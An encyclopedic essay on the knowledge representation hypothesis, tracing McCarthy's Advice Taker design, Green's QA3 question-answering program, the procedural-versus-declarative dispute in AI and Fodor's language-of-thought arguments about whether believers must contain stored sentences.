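# The Knowledge Representation Hypothesis and Explicit Beliefs in Programs

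## What the knowledge representation hypothesis says

The knowledge representation hypothesis is the claim that an intelligent machine must contain parts that an outside observer can read as statements of what the machine knows, and that these same parts cause it to act as it does. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, named the hypothesis in his 1982 MIT dissertation, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*. The idea itself had guided much of artificial intelligence (AI) since the late 1950s, when John McCarthy proposed a program called the Advice Taker. Smith thought that most AI researchers of his own day had adopted it.

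Suppose a program for planning errands has the sentence "the car is at home" in its memory. When someone at the office asks it how to get to the airport, it answers that the first step is to go home and fetch the car. Many people would readily say that the program believes the car is at home. It is harder to settle whether they would be stating a fact about the program or only using a convenient phrase. The hypothesis gives one reason to think it could be a fact: an engineer can point to the sentence in the program's memory, and the plan depends on it.

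### Belief, knowledge and propositions

When John knows that Mary will come to the party, he knows a proposition, which is the idea that a declarative sentence expresses. A proposition is true or false, and other words or another language could express the same one. John might also hope or fear that Mary will come, which is a different attitude to the same proposition. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. We can believe something without thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that we have heads, which most of us believe all day without reflecting on it. This is partly why storage is a tempting model of belief, since a sentence in memory also stays there while nothing is using it.

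Knowledge requires more than belief, since a person cannot know something false and a lucky guess does not count as knowledge. AI researchers mostly ignore the difference. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Brachman and Levesque, 2004), a standard textbook, notes it but sets it aside because the knower and the believer both take the world to be one way and not another. So the "knowledge" in the hypothesis can be false, and the hypothesis is about belief at least as much as knowledge.

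A belief ascription is a statement that a system believes something. It is literal if it states a fact about the system, and instrumental if it is only a useful way to predict what the system will do. Brachman and Levesque illustrate the instrumental kind with a chess program. Its human opponent may find it useful to think that the program made a move because it believed its queen was in danger but still wanted to attack the rook. It would be more accurate to say that a search to depth four returned a value of +7, but this doesn't help the opponent choose a reply. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls predicting a thing's behavior by ascribing beliefs and goals to it the intentional stance. We can take this stance towards almost anything, even a thermostat that "knows" the room is cold, without making any claim about what is inside it, whereas the knowledge representation hypothesis does make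 such a claim.

### Clause (a): what observers read

Smith stated the hypothesis in two ways. In the first, any process that can reason intelligently about the world must consist partly of structures "of a roughly linguistic sort" that represent what it knows and believes. Smith knows that the sun sets each evening, so on this view his mind must contain something like a sentence in an internal code that represents this fact. Another process inside him then uses this sentence and others, such as one recording that it is now tea time, to produce the thought that the sun will soon set.

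The second version is the one textbooks quote. In this version, any mechanical intelligence will have ingredients that (a) outside observers "naturally" read as "a propositional account" of what the whole process knows, and that (b) play "a formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour that shows this knowledge, regardless of how observers interpret them.

Smith's example is a process that we feel inclined to say knows dinosaurs were warm-blooded. We are inclined to say this because of its behaviour, including how it answers questions about where dinosaurs probably lived, what it assumes about other aspects of their lives, and which suggestions about their extinction it takes seriously. Clause (a) also predicts that, given the best explanation of how the process works, we will find some ingredient inside the process that we understand as representing the fact that dinosaurs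 were warm-blooded.

Brachman and Levesque show how much the hypothesis requires with two small programs in Prolog, a programming language whose statements have the form of logic. Both programs print the colour of whatever the user names. They answer that snow is white, grass is green and the sky is yellow, and reply "Beats me" to anything else, so a user could not tell them apart. The first has a separate instruction for each item, such as printing "It's white" if the question is about snow. The second has one general instruction, to look up the colour and print it, and a list of statements. One statement is `color(snow,white)`. Others record that the sky is yellow, that grass is made of vegetation, that vegetation is green, and that a thing has the colour of whatever it is made of. The program infers the colour of grass from these statements, because none of them gives it directly.

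The list in the second program is a knowledge base, a collection of stored sentences that the program consults. Prolog itself is the inference engine, the part that derives new sentences from the stored ones. A knowledge base can contain false sentences, as the yellow sky shows. According to Brachman and Levesque, only the second program fits the hypothesis, because we can read `color(snow,white)` as the proposition that snow is white. The closest line in the first program is an instruction to print something, and they remark that if it represents any belief, it is a belief about what to print.

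The two programs also show the difference between declarative knowledge, which a system holds as statements of how things are, and procedural knowledge, which its builders put directly into instructions for doing something. The procedural program is faster because it has nothing to look up. Smith gives a historical explanation of why researchers still came to prefer declarative knowledge. The general problem solvers of early AI had only thin descriptions of their subject matter and did badly on particular tasks. Researchers reacted by writing specialised procedures, which worked in small worlds but failed outside them. They then turned to representation to regain generality. Brachman and Levesque give the example of a reader who learns from a book that about half the population of Peru lives in the Andes. The reader cannot know which mental routines will one day need this fact, so it has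 to be stored as a statement that any of them can use.

The best evidence for clause (a) would be a way of reading a process's structures that observers settle on before they look at its behaviour, and that yields statements fitting what the process then does. The Prolog list passes easily, since its programmers wrote it for people to read. The clearest evidence against the clause would be a process whose answers plainly showed that it knew about dinosaurs, but in which nobody could find such a structure even with full access to its workings. Failing to find one is weaker evidence than it looks, because the code might be unfamiliar. The clause would also be in trouble if two observers read the same structure in incompatible ways and nothing favoured either reading, because neither would then be the reading that observers "naturally" adopt, as Smith's wording requires.

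Neural networks are a hard case for the hypothesis. A network consists of many simple units joined by links. Each link has a numerical weight, which training adjusts and which normally stays fixed afterwards. For each input, every unit computes a new number, its activation, from what reaches it through the links. Language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next, are large networks of this kind. A file of weights contains no line about dinosaurs. Brachman and Levesque accordingly called connectionism, the research programme that computes with such networks, perhaps the most serious challenge to the hypothesis.

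How serious this challenge is depends on which of Smith's two wordings one uses. Structures "of a roughly linguistic sort" seem to exclude the weights. The second wording doesn't mention language and requires only ingredients that observers take as a propositional account, so a pattern of weights or activations might qualify if someone found a principled way to read it.

### Clause (b): what the structures do

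Clause (b) requires that the structure help to produce the behaviour, which excludes sentences that are readable but have no effect. Comments in code, for example, are plain-English notes for other programmers, and the machine skips them. A comment reading "snow is white" would satisfy clause (a) as well as any line of Prolog could, but the program would run the same without it.

Removing a structure from a program tests whether it plays a causal role. Removing `color(snow,white)` from the second program, as Brachman and Levesque suggest, stops it from giving the colour of snow. This is good evidence that the statement plays a causal role, but it does not distinguish the two programs, because deleting the line about snow from the first would have the same result. The programs differ in how much a single change affects. Deleting the statement that vegetation is green makes the second program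 lose the colour of grass and of anything else it lists as made of vegetation. The second program can also use its existing statements for a new task, such as naming everything that is white, whereas the first would need another copy of the facts for each new task.

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn called the corresponding feature of human action cognitive penetrability. People leave a building when the fire alarm sounds, unless they believe that someone is testing it, and the belief has this effect however they acquired it. Blinking lacks this feature, since people blink at an approaching object even when they are quite sure it will stop short of the eye.

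Clause (b) is supported if changing a structure alters behaviour across many tasks in the way the structure's meaning would lead one to expect. Evidence against it would be behaviour that stays the same after the structure is removed, or that changes in ways unrelated to the structure's supposed meaning. A null result needs careful interpretation, because a program may store the same fact twice or be able to derive it from others. Deleting one copy then changes nothing, even though that copy could have produced the behaviour.

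The word "formal" adds a second requirement: the structure must have its effects through its shape alone. When a system written in Lisp, the main programming language of AI research at the time, receives the expression `(+ 2 3)` and returns 5, Smith observes that it does not know that the numeral 2 stands for the number two. He found it almost a joke that programmers call this part of the machine an interpreter. The colour program does not use meaning either. If you replace "snow" with "q17" throughout the program and in the questions people put to it, it will run exactly as before, because only the people who read the program connect the word with real snow.

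Formality in this sense still requires a meaning to disregard. In his lecture notes *The Computational Claim on Mind* (1984), Smith pointed out that it would be hard to treat an eggplant formally. Eggplants have shapes, but nobody takes them for symbols, so they have no meaning to disregard. The same notes place the thermostat at the border of computation. We can describe it as representing the temperature, but we understand its physics so well that we drop this description when pressed.

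Smith later gave up this part of his view. Rapaport (2010), in *Brian Cantwell Smith on "What Is Computing?"*, summarises a 2002 essay in which Smith denies that computation is formal in any of several senses, including the sense in which form is independent of meaning. Real computers take input from the world and act on it, and some of their symbols refer to other things inside the machine. For example, a list of the files on a disk refers to objects that the same computer can open and delete. If Smith was right in 2002, the causal half of clause (b) can still hold, but the claim that the structures work through their form alone needs revising.

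### The strong version and the weak version

Smith distinguished a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis. The strong version is that nothing can know anything unless it contains structures of the kind the clauses describe. The weak version is only that one can build a machine that knows things by means of such structures.

The strong and weak versions need different evidence. A single knower without the structures would refute the strong version. One successful machine would be enough to establish the weak version, but no number of failed projects could strictly refute it. Both tests depend on being able to recognise a knower. Smith thought this led to virtually intractable questions about what would convince us of a machine's intelligence.

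Smith wrote that, given how little anyone understood, he saw no reason to subscribe to the strong version of the hypothesis and was also sceptical of the weak one. He wanted to make the hypothesis clear, and he worked under it for the rest of the dissertation "merely because it deserves our attention". He doubted it partly because of the word "represent". In a survey of the field that he cites, most respondents used the word for a relation between symbols and the world, so that a structure might represent Don Quixote tilting at a windmill. Smith had expected them to mean a relation between symbols and knowledge. More than thirty representation systems were under development at the time, but there was no agreed account of what would make any of them successful.

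Later researchers have tended to quote Smith's sentence without his reservations, and they interpret it differently. Brachman and Levesque treat it almost as a design policy, which is to build systems whose symbolic structures justify our talk of their beliefs and see how far this goes. They leave open how much intelligent behaviour needs such structures, and they report the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's objection that novices reason from explicit knowledge, whereas a chess master simply sees the move. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues, 2023), a manifesto that grew out of a workshop of specialists, takes the hypothesis in its strong sense, as the claim that a knowledge-based approach is essential for any generally intelligent agent. It supports this claim, arguing that any ultimate theory of intelligence will need declarative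 representations, but concedes that connectionists disagree and that the question is open.

*Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) makes a more recent argument close to the strong version. It argues that language models cannot reach superhuman intelligence unless they organise knowledge as propositions, each with an identity that stays the same across languages and a degree of confidence that obeys the laws of probability. It states that a pure language model would refute this if its confidence stayed coherent when someone paraphrased or translated a claim, and carried over properly to whatever the claim entails. This test is useful for checking whether a system's attitudes attach to propositions or merely to wordings, but passing it would not clearly count against Smith's hypothesis. A model might pass because it had propositional structures somewhere in its weights, and the paper itself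 allows that fragments of such a framework may already exist there.

Even the strong version would not settle the question about the car, because it makes stored structures necessary for knowing but leaves open whether they are sufficient. A system can store a sentence without taking it to be true, for instance as an example in a grammar exercise. Smith ran into a version of this problem in 3-LISP, the programming language he designed for the dissertation. A programmer can set x to 3 or test whether x is 3, but "we cannot say that x is 3", because no expression in the language has the force of an assertion.

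Smith also argues that the meaning of a computer's symbols comes from the people who interpret them. He imagines asking his home computer for the address of a friend's farm and learning that it is on the west coast of Scotland. The computer has not referred to Scotland in any full-blooded sense, he says, since it does not know what or where Scotland is. It has typed out some characters, and he has supplied the link between them and the country. People can mean things without an observer's help, which computers could not do, at least as they stood in 1982. Smith wrote that we describe computers as meaning or referring to things because we find the description convenient, and he declined to say whether it was "a convenient truth or a convenient fiction".

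## A design on paper: McCarthy's Advice Taker

In November 1958 John McCarthy described the Advice Taker, a program that did not yet exist, to a conference on the mechanisation of thought at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, England. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) proposed that the program would solve problems by manipulating sentences in a formal language. Users would improve its behaviour by telling it things, and they would need little or no knowledge of how it worked or what it had already been told. This plan contains both clauses of Smith's later hypothesis. People can read the sentences as what the program knows, and the program acts on conclusions it draws from them based on their form.

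Other programs of the time also handled formal sentences. Newell, Simon and Shaw's Logic Theory Machine looked for proofs in logic, and Gelernter had a program for geometry. In these programs the heuristics, the rules of thumb for deciding what to try next, were part of the program code. McCarthy wanted to write the heuristics as sentences too, so that a user could correct the program's approach to a problem as easily as its starting facts.

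McCarthy connected this with common sense. He defined a program as having common sense if it works out for itself enough of what follows directly from what it already knows and what it is told, though he did not say how much is enough. He also wrote of what the program "knows" without asking whether the word was literal, a question he took up in 1979.

### Why tell a program things?

McCarthy's long-term aim was a program that learns from experience as well as people do. He argued that a program must be capable of being told something before it can be capable of learning it. His example was checkers. Arthur Samuel's checkers program adjusted the weights it gave to features of a position and remembered old games, so that it could play differently when it met a position from which it had lost. McCarthy thought that no existing or proposed scheme of this kind could discover the opposition, a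 principle about which player can force the other to give way when their pieces face each other.

McCarthy reasoned that to discover an abstraction, a machine most likely needs a fairly simple way to represent it. A machine could in principle learn any behaviour by trying out arbitrary neural networks or programs, but interesting behaviours are extremely rare among the possible ones, and a small change in strategy may require a complicated change in the network or code. He compared this to a genetic system that stored animals as blueprints, in which a mutation would usually produce a wart or parts that failed to meet. The only way he knew to express abstractions was language, so he decided to build a system that reasons verbally.

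The argument counts against blind trial and error. The rarity of good networks is much less of a problem for the methods that later trained large networks, because they calculate, for each weight, which direction of change will reduce the error. McCarthy also left room for other ways to express abstractions, since he claimed only that language was the one way "we know of."

His practical reasons for using statements have held up better. Programmers instruct a machine mainly with imperative sentences, which are orders to carry out in sequence, while people instruct one another mainly with declarative sentences about the situation, plus a few imperatives to say what they want. McCarthy granted that imperatives run faster, because the procedure is already laid out, and that they don't require the machine to have any previous knowledge. But declaratives let the instructor rely on what the machine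 has already stored, and the machine can work out their logical consequences for itself. Their meaning depends much less on their order, so it is easier to add afterthoughts. Their effect also depends less on the state of the system, so the instructor can know less about that state.

### From the desk to the airport

In McCarthy's worked example, a man sitting at his desk at home wants to get to the airport. His car is also at home, so the solution is to walk to the car and drive. The table gives McCarthy's premises in his notation, in which a comma on the left of an arrow means "and". The names of the rules, and the order of the conditions in the walking and driving rules, are not McCarthy's.

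| Name | Premise | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Places | `at(I, desk)`, `at(desk, home)`, `at(car, home)`, `at(home, county)`, `at(airport, county)` | Where everything is |
| Transitivity rule | `at(x,y), at(y,z) → at(x,z)` | A thing in a place is also in any larger place around it |
| Terrain | `walkable(home)`, `drivable(county)` | One can walk within the home and drive within the county |
| Walking rule | `at(I,y), walkable(x), at(y,x), at(z,x) → can(go(y,z,walking))` | From one spot in a walkable place, I can walk to another |
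| Driving rule | `at(I,car), at(car,y), drivable(x), at(y,x), at(z,x) → can(go(y,z,driving))` | If I am at the car, I can drive from where it is to another spot in a drivable place |
| Arrival rule | `did(go(x,y,z)) → at(I,y)` | After going somewhere, I am there |
| Goal | `want(at(I, airport))` | I want to be at the airport |
| Achievement rule | `(x → can(y)), (did(y) → z) → canachult(x,y,z)` | If x makes action y possible and y brings about z, then from x I can ultimately achieve z by doing y |
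| Chaining rule | `canachult(x,y,z), canachult(z,u,v) → canachult(x,prog(y,u),v)` | Two such actions can form a plan, y and then u |
| Action rule | `x, canachult(x,prog(y,z),w), want(w) → do(y)` | If a plan leads from the present situation to something I want, do its first action |

An immediate deduction routine was to take a list of premises and write down every conclusion that follows from them in one step. It would probably use a single rule of inference, which fills in the variables of a general sentence and then applies modus ponens, the step from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". The routine would ignore the subject matter of the sentences. The derivation runs as follows.

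1. Put the home for x, the desk for y and the car for z in the walking rule. The program already has the sentences that the home is walkable and that the desk and the car are there. One condition is left over: `at(I, desk) → can(go(desk, car, walking))`.
2. Put the county, the home and the airport in the driving rule. Again the stored sentences meet every condition but one: `at(I, car) → can(go(home, airport, driving))`.
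3. The arrival rule gives the result of the walk: `did(go(desk, car, walking)) → at(I, car)`.
4. It also gives the result of the drive: `did(go(home, airport, driving)) → at(I, airport)`.
5. The achievement rule joins the possibility of walking to its result: `canachult(at(I, desk), go(desk, car, walking), at(I, car))`.
6. It does the same for driving: `canachult(at(I, car), go(home, airport, driving), at(I, airport))`.
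7. The walk ends where the drive begins, so the chaining rule makes them one plan: `canachult(at(I, desk), prog(go(desk, car, walking), go(home, airport, driving)), at(I, airport))`.
8. The man is at his desk and wants to be at the airport, so the action rule yields `do(go(desk, car, walking))`.

The last sentence is an imperative, and the program obeys it. The main merit of a design on paper is that anyone can check it by hand. Here the conclusion follows from the premises, and no step depends on what "car" or "airport" means. But there is a gap, because the action rule applies only to plans of at least two actions. Once the man has reached the car, only driving remains, so the premises yield an order to walk to the car but no order to drive. McCarthy saw that the system would have to treat a single action as a one-step plan, and he wrote that he had not yet worked out the details.

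### How the program was to find its premises

McCarthy expected the program's intelligence, "if any", to come mainly from the procedures that choose premises for the deduction routine, because applying the routine to everything in memory would take far too long. He let the program start with almost all the premises it needed in memory, reasoning that anyone who can find their way around would have them. The exceptions were the goal and `at(I, desk)`, the second of which would come from a routine for answering "where am I".

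To find the rest, the program would use property lists, which hold specific facts about each object. McCarthy counted something as an object only if there is more to say about it than its name reveals. For most people the number 3812 is not an object, but for most Americans 1776 is, since they have stored the fact that the American Revolution began then.

The search would begin with only the goal on a main list. A small, nearly permanent list of "standing orders" would direct the program to look up its entries for goals of that form, starting with the most specific. The program would have no entry for wanting to be at the airport. The entry for wanting to be somewhere would contain the transitivity, walking, driving and arrival rules, along with an instruction to observe where the program is. The entry for wanting anything at all would contain the achievement, chaining and action rules. To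 collect the facts about places, the program would start with the property lists of the origin and the destination and work upwards, from the desk to the home and from the airport to the county.

Much of the design was conjecture. McCarthy had not worked out the contents of the standing orders, and he hoped to formalise the heuristics in a later paper before any programming started. He noted that the program would obey many of its stored rules like reflexes, without reasoning about them. He suggested that the boundary between unconscious and conscious thought in people might lie between such rules and sentences used as premises.

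### Bar-Hillel's objections

The proceedings printed a discussion after the paper. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel opened it by saying that the paper belonged in a proposed "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". Some of his objections are much stronger than others.

The weakest objection concerns the word `at`. Bar-Hillel took it to mean something like being part of a thing or right beside it, and being beside is not transitive. If it were, the first thing in a row of neighbours would be beside the last. McCarthy replied that `at` was only a convenient label for the relation between a place and a sub-place, and on that reading the rule holds. The objection also doesn't affect the derivation, which never uses the transitivity rule. Elsewhere, though, the rule lets the program conclude that the desk is in the county, and the driving rule then wrongly implies that a man at his car can drive from his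 home to his desk. The fault is in the driving rule, which allows driving between any two places in the county, whether or not a road joins them.

Bar-Hillel also complained that the example leaves out time, including when the man has to be at the airport, how far away it is and how fast the car goes. McCarthy answered that he had meant the example as an aid to thinking about kinds of reasoning, not as a practical problem. He expected that adding complexity would be easy once the conceptual difficulties were solved at this level. That is a reasonable reply about flight times, but the premises also leave out time in a more basic way. The sentence `at(I, desk)` has no date, and no premise removes it after the man has walked to the car. Unless something else does, the program will have him at both the desk and the car, and can derive the order to walk to the car again.

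The objection about alternatives is stronger. Bar-Hillel asked whether it might be cheaper to call a taxi, and whether the man could cancel his flight. He found it incredible that "walk to your car" could follow by sound deduction. McCarthy replied that the logic was meant to be faultless, although nobody could guarantee the premises, and that the conclusion was only an order to walk, not a proof that the man would reach the airport. He was right that the step is valid, but the problem then lies in the action rule, which tells the program to start on any plan that leads to something wanted. If someone added premises about taxis, the program could also derive an order to call one, and nothing in the premises would determine which order to follow.

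Neither man raised a related difficulty with the central promise that telling the program things will improve it. In ordinary deduction, a new premise can add conclusions but never remove them. Suppose a user tells the Advice Taker that the car has no fuel. The old premises still imply that the man can drive to the airport, so the program still sends him to the car. To correct this, the user would have to rewrite the driving rule, which requires knowing how someone else phrased it. Declarative sentences therefore make it much easier to add to the program's knowledge than to correct it.

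For Bar-Hillel, the decisive question was how a machine with "countless millions of facts" in memory would pick out the ones to use as premises. He doubted that any program could do this for an arbitrary problem. McCarthy's reply instead explained why he had assumed general premises in memory rather than specific ones such as "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport". With n places in the county there would be n(n−1)/2 such sentences, or 499,500 for a thousand places. Nobody has all of these in memory, so letting the machine start with them would be cheating. This is a good reason to store general rules, but it doesn't explain how to find the relevant ones.

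Oliver Selfridge, another early AI researcher, joined in to say that consistency was the wrong test. What mattered was whether McCarthy could get the program to work by making small changes to it, and "that is what we do not know yet". He had identified the limit of a design on paper. The airport example proves that the reasoning works once somebody has chosen the premises, and it makes the job of choosing them visible as a separate problem. Only a running program could show whether property lists would pick out the right sixteen sentences from a million, or how long that would take. (McCarthy counts sixteen premises, one more than the table holds, because he allows for a version that splits the transitivity rule in two.)

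### Lisp and Green's question-answering programs

The proposal's most lasting product was the programming language Lisp. McCarthy explained in *Recursive functions of symbolic expressions and their computation by machine, Part I* that his group at MIT had designed Lisp to make experiments with the Advice Taker easier. The main requirement was a system that could manipulate expressions standing for declarative and imperative sentences. In Lisp, a sentence such as `at(I, desk)` becomes a list of symbols, which a program can take apart, search and rebuild. McCarthy and Marvin Minsky noted in *Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT progress report, that Minsky and Steve Russell had also started programming a version of the Advice Taker, beginning with routines that pursue a goal by setting up subgoals.

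Cordell Green built a working system at the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s. In *Theorem-Proving by Resolution as a Basis for Question-Answering Systems*, he remarked that his program, QA3, might be called an "advice taker". The user types facts in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", and QA3 stores them as axioms. It then treats each question as a theorem to prove. Suppose the user has told it that Smith is a man and that every man is an animal, and asks whether anything is an animal. QA3 assumes that nothing is an animal. Since every man is an animal, this implies that nothing is a man, which contradicts the fact that Smith is a man, so the answer is yes. A marker carried through the proof records that Smith produced the contradiction, and QA3 adds that the animal is Smith.

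This method, called resolution, is complete, which means that if the answer follows from the axioms, it will find a proof given enough time and memory. QA3 could therefore report two kinds of failure. It answered "no proof found" when it ran out of time or space, and "insufficient information" when it completed its search and the facts did not settle the question.

QA3 achieved much of what McCarthy had promised. Adding a new relation between things required only new axioms, whereas in Bertram Raphael's SIR, an earlier question-answering program, it required a new subroutine and usually changes throughout the system. Green (1969), in his doctoral thesis, *The Application of Theorem Proving to Question-Answering Systems*, reported that QA3 answered essentially all of SIR's questions. It also answered all 23 questions in a set by W. S. Cooper, including four that Cooper's own program had missed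 and sixteen that another program, DEDUCOM, could not answer. These results are evidence that the method is general, but the question sets were small and written to test programs of this kind, so they provide little evidence of how well it would work with large bodies of knowledge.

Green wrote that QA3 "becomes inundated" when it has too many possibly relevant facts, so Bar-Hillel's decisive question had now come up with a real program. One experiment did use 300 clauses (the simple form in which QA3 stored its axioms) to suggest drugs for particular medical cases, but it relied on a special treatment for listing the members of finite sets. Users could give QA3 facts in sentences, but to change its search strategy radically they had to know Lisp and alter the program. McCarthy had wanted the search heuristics to be sentences as well, and Green hoped that his next system, QA4, would come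 closer to this.

*Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (Green, 1969) supplied the missing treatment of time by extending the method to actions that change the state of the world. Each changeable fact includes the state in which it holds, so "the man is at the desk" in one state no longer conflicts with "the man is at the car" in the next. QA3 used this to solve a puzzle about how a monkey can reach some bananas, as well as practical problems for a simple robot. However, the axioms must also specify which facts an action leaves unchanged.

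### The dispute over procedures

By the early 1970s many American researchers had turned against general theorem provers. Kowalski's *The Early Years of Logic Programming* (1988) describes Green's work as perhaps the first high point of logic in AI and recalls the "massive backlash" that followed. In his account the most influential critic was Terry Winograd, whose program SHRDLU held conversations about a table of toy blocks. Winograd and others wanted to put knowledge into procedures and replace general provers with problem solvers built for particular subjects.

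Winograd (1974), in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, described the choice between logic and programs as a trade-off. Logic is modular. Each fact is valid whatever else is in the system, so a newcomer can add one without changing the others. But logic is also inefficient, and the existing logic systems had worked only with small sets of facts, usually fewer than a hundred and often fewer than ten. A program doesn't have to work out what to do next, because the programmer has already decided, and it can include a great deal of specific knowledge without slowing down. But a change to one subroutine can have far-reaching effects on others, and the program can do only what its programmers planned for. Winograd also noted that the logic systems had nothing that corresponded to a person asking which facts seem likely to be relevant.

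A year later Winograd went further, in a chapter quoted at length in the blog post *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction* (2012). He wrote that knowledge of how to stack blocks is most naturally a program for stacking them. He accepted that second-order knowledge, meaning knowledge about how to use other knowledge, could in theory be declarative, but thought it extremely difficult to state outside a particular reasoning process. This goes against McCarthy's plan to write the heuristics as sentences, and Green's experience with search strategies supports Winograd. Minsky, McCarthy's original partner on the Advice Taker, had also moved away from separate sentences. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), he argued that the units of reasoning should be larger, with their facts and procedures more closely connected.

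Carl Hewitt's programming language Planner was a compromise: it stores simple facts such as `(ON A B)`, much as a logic system does, but its general rules are small programs. One rule gets block X onto block Y by clearing the top of Y, grasping X, moving it there and letting go. Programs don't have to call this rule by name, because Planner finds it by matching its pattern against the current goal. The programmer can also recommend which rules to try first.

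Kowalski, a logician who worked on theorem proving in Edinburgh, thought that much of the criticism of logic was really criticism of early theorem provers. Given a rule with n conditions, one standard method would try to establish them in every possible order. McCarthy's driving rule has five conditions, so the method would do the same work in 120 different orders. By the early 1970s several researchers had found how to avoid this repetition, and Kowalski believed that most of Green's examples would then have run far more successfully. He and his colleagues went on to develop logic programming, in which a sentence such as "A if B" is both a statement and a procedure for showing A by showing B. Prolog, the language of Brachman and Levesque's colour programs, came out of this work. Logic programming weakened the opposition between statements and procedures, but a program with a million sentences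 would still have to choose which ones to use. Projects such as Cyc, which set out to write down common sense by hand, inherited that problem.

In Smith's account, this dispute led researchers to the knowledge representation hypothesis. They hoped to regain generality while still controlling the reasoning as effectively as procedures did. His account explains why so many researchers held the view by 1982, but not where it came from, since McCarthy had proposed such a system before the procedural reaction began. Smith cites the Advice Taker as a clear example of a further idea, which he called the reflection hypothesis: if a program can reason about the world by manipulating representations of it, it can also reason about itself by manipulating representations of its own operations. Systems built on stored knowledge had become flexible about their subject matter but remained rigid in how they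 reasoned. Researchers hoped to fix this by writing down knowledge about reasoning too, which is what McCarthy had wanted from heuristics written as sentences.

People also disagree about whether this dispute has any bearing on belief. The philosopher Jason Stanley, in his book *Know How* (2011), holds that the AI distinction concerns only how a system derives its knowledge. The blog post argues against him that procedures and statements are different kinds of state. Both sides discuss an example from the psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner. A program can store the general statement that every human is mortal and consult it when needed. Or it can have a procedure that records, for each new human entered into the database, that this individual is mortal. Both programs will end up with the sentence "Socrates is mortal". Only the first contains a sentence that an observer would naturally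 read as meaning that all humans are mortal, although the second behaves, for each human entered, as if it believed this.

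## Philosophical argument: must a believer contain stored sentences?

The program that records each new human as mortal may also believe that all humans are mortal, depending on what belief requires. According to the strong version of Smith's hypothesis, a knower must contain structures that observers can read as an account of what it knows. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known defence of a similar requirement for human minds. McCarthy did not impose this requirement in his 1979 treatment of the question, and Daniel Dennett argued against it with the example of a chess program.

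### Fodor's inner sentences

In 1975 Fodor revived the medieval idea that people think in a mental language, now often called Mentalese. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains, Mentalese has words that combine into sentences, and the meaning of a sentence depends on its words and their arrangement. It has no sounds, and its words need not match those of English. Its defenders hold that these sentences are literally in the head. In an example from Crane (1990), in *The Language of Thought*, Albert believes that Arthur loves Agnes. On this view, his head must contain a physical item with that meaning, made of parts that stand for Arthur, for loving and for Agnes. The same kinds of parts appear in his other thoughts about Arthur or Agnes. The item need not look like writing, any more than a sentence in a computer's memory does.

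Fodor's theory makes two claims. The first is that a person believes that p if and only if the person has a certain computational relation to a mental sentence that means that p. This relation is defined by what the sentence does, such as serving as a premise in reasoning and combining with desires to produce action. Philosophers say that the sentence is in the person's "belief box", which stands for this role rather than a place in the brain. The same sentence in the "desire box" would have different effects, and the person would want p to be true. The second claim is that thinking is a causal sequence of such sentences. For example, when someone thinks that it is going to rain and decides to go indoors, an inner sentence about rain causes another about going indoors.

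Fodor wanted to show that our everyday explanations of what people do, in terms of their beliefs and desires, could be literally true. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) he proposed that a scientific psychology would bear them out if it recognised states that meet three conditions:

1. They are semantically evaluable, which means that they can match the world or fail to. A belief can be true or false, and a desire can be fulfilled or frustrated.
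2. They have causal powers.
3. Most of the everyday generalisations about beliefs and desires are true of them. One such generalisation is that people who want something, and believe that they can get it only by taking a step within their power, will try to take that step, other things being equal.

Fodor stipulated these conditions instead of arguing for them because he thought "squabbling about intuitions" was vulgar. In *Staving Off Catastrophe*, their review of the book, Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991) ask why beliefs should need the support of a science, since no science mentions comfortable chairs and nobody doubts that they exist. They answer on Fodor's behalf that beliefs are part of a causal explanation of behaviour, so if science finds nothing that corresponds to them, the explanation is false.

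A state could be true or false, cause action and fit the everyday generalisations whatever its internal form. Fodor proposed stored sentences to explain how a single state could meet all three conditions, so the argument that a believer must contain them depends on how good that explanation is.

### Why the states should be sentences

Fodor was struck by how much trains of thought resemble arguments. Suppose Ann believes the match is off if it rains, and then sees that it is raining. These two beliefs cause her to believe that the match is off. They also entail it, so if they are true, the new belief is true too. It is puzzling that the causes and the logic agree, because a belief's meaning is not a physical force that could produce another belief.

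Computers offer a solution, because a symbol's form can both affect a machine physically and correspond to its meaning. A machine that applies modus ponens responds only to the shapes of the symbols, but because the rule is valid, it never derives a false sentence from true ones. Fodor compared the form of a symbol to the geometry of a key, which determines the locks it will open. If beliefs are inner sentences and the brain works on their form, Ann's thoughts can follow logic without anything in her head having to understand the sentences.

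The Advice Taker's deduction routine followed this scheme on paper and QA3 followed it in a running program, so stored sentences can do what Fodor needed them to do. He also held that every other available theory of mental processes had been refuted. That is much weaker support, because it lasts only until someone produces a rival. Crane notes that people who favour connectionist models might deny that cognitive science needs Fodor's picture.

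Another argument starts from the productivity of thought, our ability to think new thoughts without any obvious limit. Someone who can think that Arthur loves Agnes can also think that Arthur eats cheese or that Alf loves baseball. A finite brain cannot hold a separate, unstructured state for each possible thought, but it can hold a limited stock of parts and rules for combining them. English works this way, and according to Fodor, thought does too.

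Fodor also used a version of the argument that doesn't depend on infinity, since one might object that nobody ever thinks more than a finite number of thoughts. *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* sets it out in steps. Anyone who understands the words "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". To understand a sentence is to grasp the thought that it normally conveys. So anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John, and the best explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order. Because the second step is about understanding sentences, the argument applies only to thinkers who have a language. It doesn't cover a dog, which might be able to think that the cat is chasing it without being able to think that it is chasing the cat. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn later used the argument against neural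 networks as models of the mind.

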